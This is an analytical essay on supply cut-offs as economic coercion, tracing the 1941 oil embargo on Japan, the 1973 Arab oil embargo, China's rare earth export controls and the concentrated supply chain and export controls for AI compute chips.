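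Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete oil embargo on Japan. Jonathan Utley argued in *Upstairs, Downstairs at Foggy Bottom* (1976) that Roosevelt had planned to tighten or loosen the restrictions depending on how Japan behaved, but officials turned them into a complete embargo and he found out only in September. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thought Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo without having to announce it. Either way, he left it in place because resuming sales by then would have looked like a retreat.

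Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor on 31 July that Japan had enough oil for two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. On 5 November the head of Japan's planning board presented a more detailed forecast, which Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). It assumed that Japan would attack and capture the East Indies. The figures are in millions of kilolitres, and the new supply includes home production, synthetic oil and captured oil:

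| | Available at start | New supply | Use | Left at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of war | 6.9 | 0.85 | 5.2 | 2.55 |
| Second year | 2.55 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| Third year | 0.15 | 5.3 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres of oil in stock, but the planners set aside 1.5 million as a minimum reserve. On these figures Japan could just about fight for three years. If it waited, it would use up its stock without imports to replace it, while the American navy grew. Nagano complained in October that the fleet was burning 400 tonnes an hour.

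Japan could have got its oil back by meeting the American demands. On 20 November it offered to move its troops out of southern Indochina if the United States resumed oil supplies. American officials considered a three-month compromise that included some oil, but dropped it. Their note of 26 November called on Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. General Tojo, the prime minister, had already argued that leaving China would waste four years of war and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

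The freeze probably decided when Japan attacked more than whether it would expand. The argument that the cut-off caused the war is that Japan's naval leaders, who had doubted they could win a long war with the United States, came to believe they had to fight while they still had fuel. But Japan's leaders had already agreed on 2 July, before the freeze, to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart showed in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) that Japanese officers had wanted a self-sufficient empire since the First World War. If the United States had kept selling oil, it would have supplied the fuel for Japan's expansion.

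The participation constraint described earlier still applies, but the outside option has to include taking the input by force. Japan's leaders thought capturing Dutch oilfields was better than giving up China, but they misjudged both the war and the oil supply. Japan captured the fields quickly, but American submarines sank the tankers. The forecast had assumed 4.5 million kilolitres of oil from the region in the third year, but about 1 million reached Japan in 1944 and none in 1945.

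### The Arab oil embargo of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to regain land they had lost in 1967. On 17 October Arab oil ministers meeting in Kuwait agreed to cut production by at least 5 per cent a month until Israel withdrew from all the territory it had occupied in 1967 and the Palestinians regained their rights. Over the next few days, after President Richard Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel, Arab governments also stopped selling oil to the United States. They soon cut off the Netherlands as well, which they considered too friendly to Israel.

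The embargo on particular countries did not work as intended, because oil from one country can usually replace oil from another and the international companies decided where most tankers went. They sent more Iranian and Nigerian oil to the countries under embargo and more Arab oil to everyone else. The United States, Western Europe and Japan all ended up short by less than a fifth of the oil they had expected to use, although the Arab governments regarded some as friends and others as enemies.

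Cutting production was far more effective, because rerouting could not replace oil that stayed in the ground. Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991) puts Arab output at 20.8 million barrels a day in early October and 15.8 million in December. Other producers made up only 0.6 million of the difference, leaving the non-communist world about 9 per cent short. Fearing deeper shortages, buyers bid against one another for the remaining oil. The posted price, on which Gulf governments based their taxes, rose from about $3 a barrel before the crisis to $11.65 in January 1974. American motorists also queued for hours, partly because their government held down the price of petrol and divided supplies between regions by formula.

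Arab governments had also tried an oil embargo in June 1967, but they gave up within three months. The United States had idle wells then, and its ability to pump more oil protected the producers' customers. By 1973, the producers' political aims had hardly changed, but the United States was already pumping as fast as it could.

The production cut also cost the producers no money. A government that sold 25 per cent less oil but earned nearly four times as much on each barrel would still take in almost three times as much as before. Most controllers lose money when they carry out a threat, but the Arab producers didn't, so they could have kept the cut going for a long time.

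### What the embargo won, and what it cost the producers later

On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation of the land it had taken in 1967. The Arab ministers then exempted all of them except the Netherlands from the next monthly cut. Japan, which imported almost all its oil, issued a similar statement on 22 November and said it might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. The ministers declared Japan a friendly country on 25 December. These were real changes of position, particularly for Japan, which defied American wishes. But they required little sacrifice and could not force Israel to withdraw its troops.

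The United States had more influence over Israel, and US secretary of state Henry Kissinger negotiated an agreement in January 1974 under which Israeli forces pulled back from the Suez Canal. Most Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, although Israel still held nearly all the land it had taken in 1967. In *The Power of Oil* (1988), Roy Licklider compared five target countries and found that the embargo had barely changed their policies towards Israel. The embargo may have made Kissinger hurry, though he had his own reasons for wanting a ceasefire that would keep the Soviet Union out.

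European governments had also refused to share oil openly with the Netherlands until the Dutch reminded their neighbours how much Dutch natural gas they burned. To avoid another such scramble, sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974. Members agreed to build up emergency stocks, later set at 90 days of net imports, and to share oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent or more. France stayed out until 1992, partly because it did not want to provoke the producers. Members still use the stocks and, according to the IEA, made their largest release in March 2026, during renewed trouble in the Middle East. The IEA now also recommends stockpiling critical minerals as a short-term buffer.

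Ninety days of stocks would not have protected anyone against a cut lasting years. The high price gave importers much more protection, because it paid for oil from Alaska, the North Sea and Mexico, for French nuclear power stations, and for cars and factories that used less fuel. The producers that cut supplies made a fortune within months, but as a result they lost much of their market within twelve years. The members of OPEC, the wider group of oil exporters to which the main Arab producers belonged, supplied about half of the world's oil in 1973 and less than 30 per cent in 1985. The price collapsed the next year.

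### China and Japan in 2010

Rare earths are seventeen metals with very similar chemistry. Neodymium and praseodymium go into the strongest permanent magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help those magnets keep their strength in a hot motor. By about 2010 China produced 97 per cent of the world's supply, according to a report by the political scientist Eugene Gholz cited in the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014).

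On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested its captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up rare earths bound for Japan. Many studies, including *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, treat this as a deliberate cut-off. The Chinese government denied imposing one, and the political scientist Iain Johnston argued in 2013 that Japanese port records showed no clear sign of it. China had already reduced its export quotas for all countries that July, so shipments would have fallen anyway.

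Japan released the captain on 24 September, within days of the first reports. No factory can have run out of rare earths by then, so if rare earths influenced the decision at all, it was because Japan feared what might follow. China was also holding four Japanese employees of a construction company and had broken off high-level contacts, and either could also explain the release.

The effects over the following years are clearer. In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) chose this episode because economic sanctions should work best when a near-monopolist presses a heavily dependent customer, but they found that buyers and sellers adjusted in many ways that kept the cost to Japan down. *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, a commentary from Human Progress, an organisation that favours free markets, lists several adjustments. Smugglers moved material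 out through neighbouring countries because Beijing couldn't police thousands of small miners. Oil refineries switched to other catalysts for a time, and magnet makers changed their alloys to use less rare earth. Prices soared in 2011 and soon fell back.

Some foreign manufacturers may have benefited. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, which uses the 2010 restrictions as a test, finds that cutting foreign competitors off from an input can push them to develop better technology. This response can be strong enough to help the industries the restriction was meant to harm.

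Japan paid for research into substitutes and for stockpiles, and in 2011 Japanese public and private investors lent the Australian miner Lynas $250 million. Over the next decade, the share of Japan's rare earths that came from China fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. The United States had less success. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California when prices were high, but went bankrupt in 2015 after they fell.

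### Licences in April 2025 and foreign-made goods in October

China's next restrictions were much harder to avoid. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and many products made from them. Exporters apply to the Ministry of Commerce (Holland & Knight, 2025). Officials can restrict exports without a public ban by approving applications slowly or approving fewer of them. They also learn from the applications who uses each material and for what, which Farrell and Newman would call a panopticon effect.

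Some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production, according to the IEA report described in Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025*. A car needs only a few hundred grams to a few kilograms of magnets, but a carmaker can't ship it without them.

On 9 October China announced six further sets of controls. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to magnets and certain chipmaking materials even if a foreign company had made them abroad. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export such goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The rule also covered parts that contained the magnets, so a $200 motor with 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would have needed a licence. The notice also applied, regardless of value, to goods that used Chinese rare earths and were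 made with Chinese rare earth technology.

The ministry would in principle refuse licences for military use. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips (14 nanometres or smaller, or memory with at least 256 layers) and for AI research with possible military uses.

China had no inspectors in foreign motor factories, so it relied on paperwork. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration stating the Chinese rare earth content and the buyer's duty to get a licence before exporting. Britain's conditions on coal had passed from shipowners to the companies that hired their ships in much the same way. A buyer who ignored the declaration would risk losing its Chinese supply, though it's hard to see how the ministry would have found out if the part was several steps down the chain.

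These rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but did not. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce. The United States lowered some tariffs and paused a recent extension of its own export controls. On 7 November China suspended all six October announcements until 10 November 2026 (announcement number 70, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号*, 2025). The White House had also said that China would issue general licences for American users and their suppliers (Pillsbury, *China suspends export controls*).

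### What happened when the suspension ran out

China extended its suspension of new rare earth export controls for two months. The Ministry of Commerce announced on 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, that it would continue until 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Three days earlier, the United States had made a matching move. It extended 178 tariff exemptions and a pause on port fees for Chinese ships until 9 January, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026).

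In December 2024, China separately banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It later suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, then extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA, in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), that the general licensing requirements and the prohibition on sales to American military users remained in force.

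China never suspended the licensing rules of April 2025 either, and they seem to have kept restricting trade throughout the truce. From November 2025 to September 2026 China sent the United States an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the rare earth compounds and metals the rules cover, down from 76.8 tonnes before they took effect. These figures exclude finished magnets and come from the investment firm Sprott, as cited in finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Sprott has a fund of rare earth companies outside China, so it has an interest in the shortage, but it took the numbers from trade data. American officials were dissatisfied too, and on 6 November the US trade representative pressed China to carry out its existing promises in full, including those on rare earths, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国继续暂停实施24%对美加征关税税率 为期两个月*.

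Prices also suggest that smugglers could no longer move large quantities. In mid-November 2026 dysprosium oxide cost nearly 22 times as much in Europe as in China, and yttrium oxide cost about 185 times as much in North America as in China. Large-scale smuggling would have narrowed those gaps. Since 2010 China had merged its rare earth producers into a few state-controlled groups, which left far fewer small miners to police.

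Japan, the country with the most practice at coping with such shortages, also ran short. China restricted sales of goods with military uses to Japan in January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. In the first half of the year, Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 per cent to 13 tonnes, and its yttrium imports fell by 74 per cent. These figures appear in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper has an interest in stressing them, but they come from Japan's finance ministry via the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

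### Why new mines were not enough

Workers crush and concentrate the ore from a mine. A separation plant then divides the concentrate into individual rare earths by passing it through hundreds of tanks of acid and solvent, because the elements are so alike chemically. Other plants turn the resulting oxides into metal, the metal into alloy and the alloy into magnets. A mine owner without these later plants still has to sell to whoever owns them. The owners of Mountain Pass after Molycorp sent most of their concentrate to China for years, and in October 2026 the company behind South Africa's Steenkampskraal mine said it had lined up Chinese buyers for its first sales.

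China's share of mining fell after 2010, but its control of the later stages grew. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the main type of permanent magnet, up from about half in 2005. A controller's power depends most on the last few per cent of supply, so a new separation or magnet plant outside China reduces that power more than another mine of the same size.

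Japan's support for Lynas had secured mainly the lighter rare earths, such as neodymium. Lynas did not produce separated heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, until May 2025, nearly fifteen years after the dispute over the fishing captain. China's April 2025 controls applied mostly to these heavier elements, for which its customers had made the least progress in finding other suppliers.

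The October announcements would also have made it harder to build replacements. UDN lists controls on rare earth processing equipment and on mining, separation and magnet-making technology, as well as a ban on Chinese citizens helping foreign projects with any of these without permission. These measures are suspended along with the rest, but a company planning a plant that will take years to build can't rely on a two-month suspension.

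### Prices, stocks and demands

Oil prices stayed high for more than a decade after 1973, long enough for an oil company to develop a new field and recover its investment. Rare earth prices fell within about two years of their 2011 peak, and most of the new projects failed. Buyers who used less and smugglers who sold more would have lowered prices even if China had not planned it. But the adjustments that Gholz and Hughes credit with protecting Japan in 2010 also removed the incentive to build the plants it needed in 2026.

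Governments are now trying to supply that incentive. The US Defense Department has guaranteed MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, and Lynas had minimum prices for more than half its output by October 2026. A lender can use a guaranteed price, but not today's price of a scarce oxide, to judge whether a refinery will repay its loan. Refining outside China is growing from a small base (BOFIT, *China retains dominance of critical raw material production*, 2026), although worldwide investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025.

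A stockpile large enough to last while new mines and plants are built could cost less for rare earths than for oil. The United States used to buy 76.8 tonnes of the controlled compounds from China each month, so a year's supply would weigh about 920 tonnes, or some 46 lorry loads. Building that stock is difficult now because buyers can store only what Chinese officials license beyond their immediate needs. A government has to build it before the dominant supplier restricts exports. Even a large stock doesn't always make it safer to threaten a country, since Japan's leaders decided in 1941 to go to war before their oil stock ran out.

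The cut-offs that did the most damage did not necessarily win the largest concessions. Japan lost nine-tenths of its oil in 1941 and gave up nothing, because the Americans were demanding what it had spent four years fighting to keep. In 2010 it may have lost only a few weeks' shipments of rare earths, but it released the one man China wanted freed. European governments and Japan could satisfy the Arab producers in 1973 with a statement, and Trump could lower tariffs he had imposed a few months earlier. But the countries short of oil could not themselves meet the demand that Israel leave all the territory it took in 1967, because they did not hold the land.

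## Who controls the supply of AI compute?

China can restrict rare earths effectively because most of the refineries and magnet plants are on its territory, but no country has every stage of AI compute within its borders. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, has more than 4,000 chips designed by the American company Nvidia. Abu Dhabi's government owns it and Oracle, also an American company, runs it, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by a Washington think tank. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines, and the chips need an American licence to enter the Emirates.

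Who controls compute depends on the kind of control. The country where chips are located can inspect them, seize them or cut off their electricity. Their owner decides who uses them from day to day. The company that designed them decides who gets the next ones. A government with legal authority over a sale can block it even if the companies want it.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

About three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States in May 2025, and 15 per cent was in China, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. A GPU cluster is a large group of accelerator chips that work together. CNAS's index, last updated in August 2026, puts 90 per cent of the computing power for advanced AI in the United States and China. CNAS cites Epoch's 2025 page for this figure, so it appears to be the sum of Epoch's two shares rather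 than a separate estimate. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites CNAS when it says that two countries "control" about 90 per cent, but Epoch measured only where the clusters were.

Epoch based the 2025 estimate on a list of known clusters. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled the list, thought it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total computing performance. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in Epoch's data are lower bounds, because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

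Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and domestic production. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. The combined share of about 82 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that the two countries' share has fallen from 90 per cent, because the older estimate counted large clusters at one date and the newer one counts chips delivered over several years.

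Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The share located in the United States is almost the same, but only by coincidence, because the five companies have many data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch thinks made up about a third of China's compute. Including them would raise the Chinese share to about 8 per cent, but Epoch's estimate of the smuggling is very uncertain, ranging from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

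Many of the heaviest users of AI compute own very little of it. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but both rented nearly all of that compute.

### From the cloud back to the lithography machine

The supply of compute becomes more concentrated further up the chain. Akimitsu collected the shares in the table, mostly from market researchers' figures for 2025. The last column is a rough judgement of how many other suppliers could do much of the leading firm's work.

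| Stage | Leading share | Home government | Alternatives to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% | United States | Many, but most large ones are American or Chinese |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, 86% | United States | Three American (Google, AMD, Amazon) and one Chinese (Huawei) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, 74% | United States; Germany for Siemens | Two, if one of the three refused |
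| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | Two, both behind (Samsung, Intel) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Taiwan | Two or three, with much less capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | South Korea | Two (Samsung, Micron) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | None |

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's fabrication share at 92 per cent, but credits the figure to a 2021 source. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the American policy institute IAPS, gives about 90 per cent for TSMC. Taiwan's share and TSMC's are no longer the same, because TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

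Nvidia's 86 per cent figure overstates its share of the world's AI compute. Google holds around 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute*). Google's TPUs therefore provide about 19 per cent of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia can't have supplied more than about 81 per cent. The figures most likely differ because market researchers count sales, and Google has mostly used its TPUs itself or rented them out rather than selling them.

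Google's chips, called TPUs, are becoming a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom, the American company that supplies them, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, and both companies are subject to the same export law. Switching from Nvidia to Google therefore makes a customer less vulnerable to a dispute with Nvidia, but doesn't reduce the risk from an earthquake in Taiwan or a US government order.

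### What the United States can't make alone

American companies design most of the chips and supply much of the equipment that makes them. Five firms sell about 70 per cent of that equipment, and three of them (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American. The others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The United States still depends on its allies at several stages. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung together supply about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, an estimate based on Akimitsu's concentration index, which implies that Samsung and Micron have roughly equal shares. Japan sells chipmakers their materials and specialised machines, so its role is less visible. Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the largest of the five firms that make 90 per cent of silicon wafers, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced lithography. ASML in turn depends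 on the United States, because its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its machines.

China also controls part of the supply chain. It produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and has once banned gallium sales to the United States.

Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. This gives the United States a large advantage, but it would still suffer badly if Taiwan's factories stopped.

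### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export controls normally apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the US Commerce Department can also require a licence for goods that have never been in the United States, if their maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from American technology.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC has to check whether American technology is used to make the chip, whether the chip is powerful enough for the controls to apply, and whether the rule covers the buyer or the destination. If all three conditions are met, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer. The first condition is nearly always met, because every leading-edge factory uses American tools.

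The rule dates from 1959, but few people outside the field had heard of it before the United States tightened it against Huawei in 2020. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and stopped shipping to it in September. The United States applied the rule to advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Taiwan and South Korea did not have to change their own laws for these controls to work.

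The United States can fine companies that break the rule. In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei drives that it had made abroad. A foreign chipmaker has more to fear from losing American tools, software and spare parts, since its factory would soon struggle to run without them. But because the rule depends on factories using American equipment, it gives every company that sells to China a reason to replace that equipment, and it would not reach a factory that replaced all of it.

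### How far the allies have followed

The United States prefers its allies to adopt their own export controls, because a Dutch ban on a Dutch machine applies whether or not the machine contains American parts. After American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it also began to require export licences for some of the older deep ultraviolet machines, and Japan began to require them for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Neither government named China in its rules.

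Following US export controls was costly for allies. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and the Dutch government was slower to restrict the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already had. But allies that adopted similar controls kept more authority over their own companies. When the United States extended its rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had such controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

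South Korea was in a harder position because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China. Both had standing American permission to send tools to these factories until 2025, when the United States replaced it with annual approvals. Taiwan moved closer to the American position in June 2025, when it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, on its own control list.

The allies have therefore followed the United States most closely on the most advanced equipment, and less closely on older machines and servicing. It's hard to tell how far they did so because they agreed. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own security worries about China, but they also knew that the United States could apply its own controls to many of their companies' products anyway.

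American control has limits even where American companies lead. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, as part of a truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare earth exports. Each country had been withholding something the other couldn't easily replace.

### What a company can decide without a government

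When chips are scarce, the seller decides which buyers wait. Jonathan Ross, then head of Groq, a small rival chip company, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their deliveries if they also bought elsewhere. Nvidia says it allocates chips fairly, and Ross had an obvious interest in making the accusation. Nvidia's largest customers have protection that a university or start-up lacks. Four or five of them have provided about half of the company's data-centre revenue (Epoch AI), and several design their own chips, so Nvidia would take a risk by treating them badly.

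Cloud companies have similar power over their tenants. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the companies can reserve scarce processors for themselves. They may also compete with the customers they supply. Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds rival models.

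Cloud providers can also refuse service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. No government had ordered this. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Two months earlier, Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

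Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power "private governance" and considers it most dangerous when a service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the customer has no effective way to challenge them. The Israeli unit apparently had another provider to go to, and Nayara could go to court. Switching providers is harder for a customer that has built its data, security and staff training around one company's system.

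A government can remove the other providers as well. Akimitsu's concentration index for cloud services is only 1,410 if we count companies separately, but at least 63², or 3,969, if we count Amazon, Microsoft and Google as one supplier under American law. But the US government doesn't run data centres for these companies' customers or decide day to day whose work goes first. American export law also applies less clearly to renting out a chip that stays where it is than to shipping one.

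### Is this hegemonic control?

The case for calling the United States a hegemon in compute is strong when judged by what other countries can do without it. IAPS argues that the production of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than oil production was during the Second World War. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national compute project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Of the more than 170 government-backed infrastructure and model projects in its index, over three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Countries that build their own data centres to avoid American cloud companies usually fill them with American-designed chips.

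The case against calling the United States dominant is that it leads a group whose members it can't replace, and that companies with their own interests own most of the assets. Its position could also weaken. American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition at home. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) wants the United States to use its lead to shape the rules for AI, but warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers. Some close allies were already calling for non-American compute.

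Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the power to stop supply with the power to provide it. The American financial coalition described earlier is powerful because its members' shares add up, and a target could turn to any member that left. The makers of an AI chip, however, depend on one another in sequence, so whoever controls an irreplaceable stage can stop production. The United States can therefore block most sales of advanced chips by itself, but it can't supply them by itself.

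The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle stop production too, but they have much less reason to try, since they rely on American tools, customers and, in different ways, military support. Because production needs every step in the supply chain, China's gain would also be limited if one of them stopped cooperating with the United States. South Korean memory would help Huawei only as far as China could make the rest of the accelerator, and with Dutch machines China would still lack American design software.

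The term "hegemon" fits the United States when it denies advanced chips to a rival, because it can do this quickly and its allies have mostly gone along. The term fits less well when the United States wants lasting concessions from those allies, because it needs their work for every chip, even though they can't easily leave the arrangement.

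## What has the United States required in return for chips and models?

Since January 2025, the United States has used its power over sales of advanced AI chips to ask Gulf states for investment and for looser ties with China, Nvidia for a share of its revenue from China, and data centres around the world for information about their customers. Some of these demands are part of settlements, some set a price for a sale, and some help keep chips and models away from a buyer whatever it offers.

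### Three classes of country

The Biden administration issued the most ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. The rule divided the world into three tiers, which *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares to first class, coach and no ticket. The 18 close allies and chipmaking countries in tier 1 could buy unlimited advanced chips. China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo were in tier 3 and could buy none. All other countries were in tier 2, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen.

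Each tier 2 country could import the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip at the time, between 2025 and the end of 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s didn't count towards the cap. A tier 2 company could apply for a special status that would let it have about 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. To get it, the company needed approval from four US government departments and had to show that it was cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers. The US government also strongly encouraged the company to get a formal assurance from its own government first.

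American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in tier 1 countries as a whole. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country, so a company with a million H100s could have had up to 70,000 in Malaysia. They also had to meet 19 requirements, which included vetting staff, reporting where they installed chips and disposing of old ones securely. Under the rule, companies would also have needed a licence to export the *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy) of the most advanced closed models.

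Tier 2 countries could get chips if they protected the chips and dropped Chinese suppliers. But according to CSIS, the rule was meant to keep even the countries that complied at least a generation behind the most advanced models.

The government's main aim was to prevent smuggling. Officials couldn't track every chip after its sale, so they wanted fewer chips in places from which they might reach China. They also wanted companies to train the most powerful models in countries that could protect them from theft. *Silent Saboteurs*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, infers that the government also aimed to tie other countries to American technology and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Requiring a licence everywhere and then granting exemptions gave the government leverage over the cloud companies, because each needed an exemption to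 build abroad.

CSIS thought the rule might drive away the countries it was meant to tie to the United States. Many governments had accepted American controls aimed at China, but now they could see the same controls aimed at themselves. They might not side with China, but they could work together on a less advanced alternative that was good enough for most purposes. The rule also gave developers in tier 2 a reason to publish their models, since published weights needed no licence, and Chinese companies were already leading contributors to open models. It divided the European Union by putting only ten of its 27 members in tier 1.

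CSIS also makes a weaker objection, that the country cap would have shrunk from about 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Both sets of chips do the same amount of computing, so a tier 2 country would have fallen behind only relative to countries that had no cap.

The rule would have hurt some tier 2 countries much more than others. Malaysia had the most to lose, because it was expanding its data centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to a projected 3,500 in 2027, partly for Chinese tenants. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because they had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip.

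Nobody found out which forecasts were right, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement came just before the end of the 120 days that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had given companies to comply. Nvidia had opposed the rule, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported, and so had some allies.

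At the same time, Commerce issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. It soon removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its announcement, after China protested. Countries were now free of the caps, but the United States was trying to discourage them from using the main alternative to its own chips. In the model of coercion described earlier, discouraging the use of an alternative strengthens a controller, just as improving its own product does.

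### Chips for investment in the Gulf

In the same week, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of each year's chips, and American companies would run the other 400,000 in the UAE.

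In return for chips, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, so that nobody could divert the chips. G42 had begun to distance itself from China earlier. By the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and was removing Chinese equipment.

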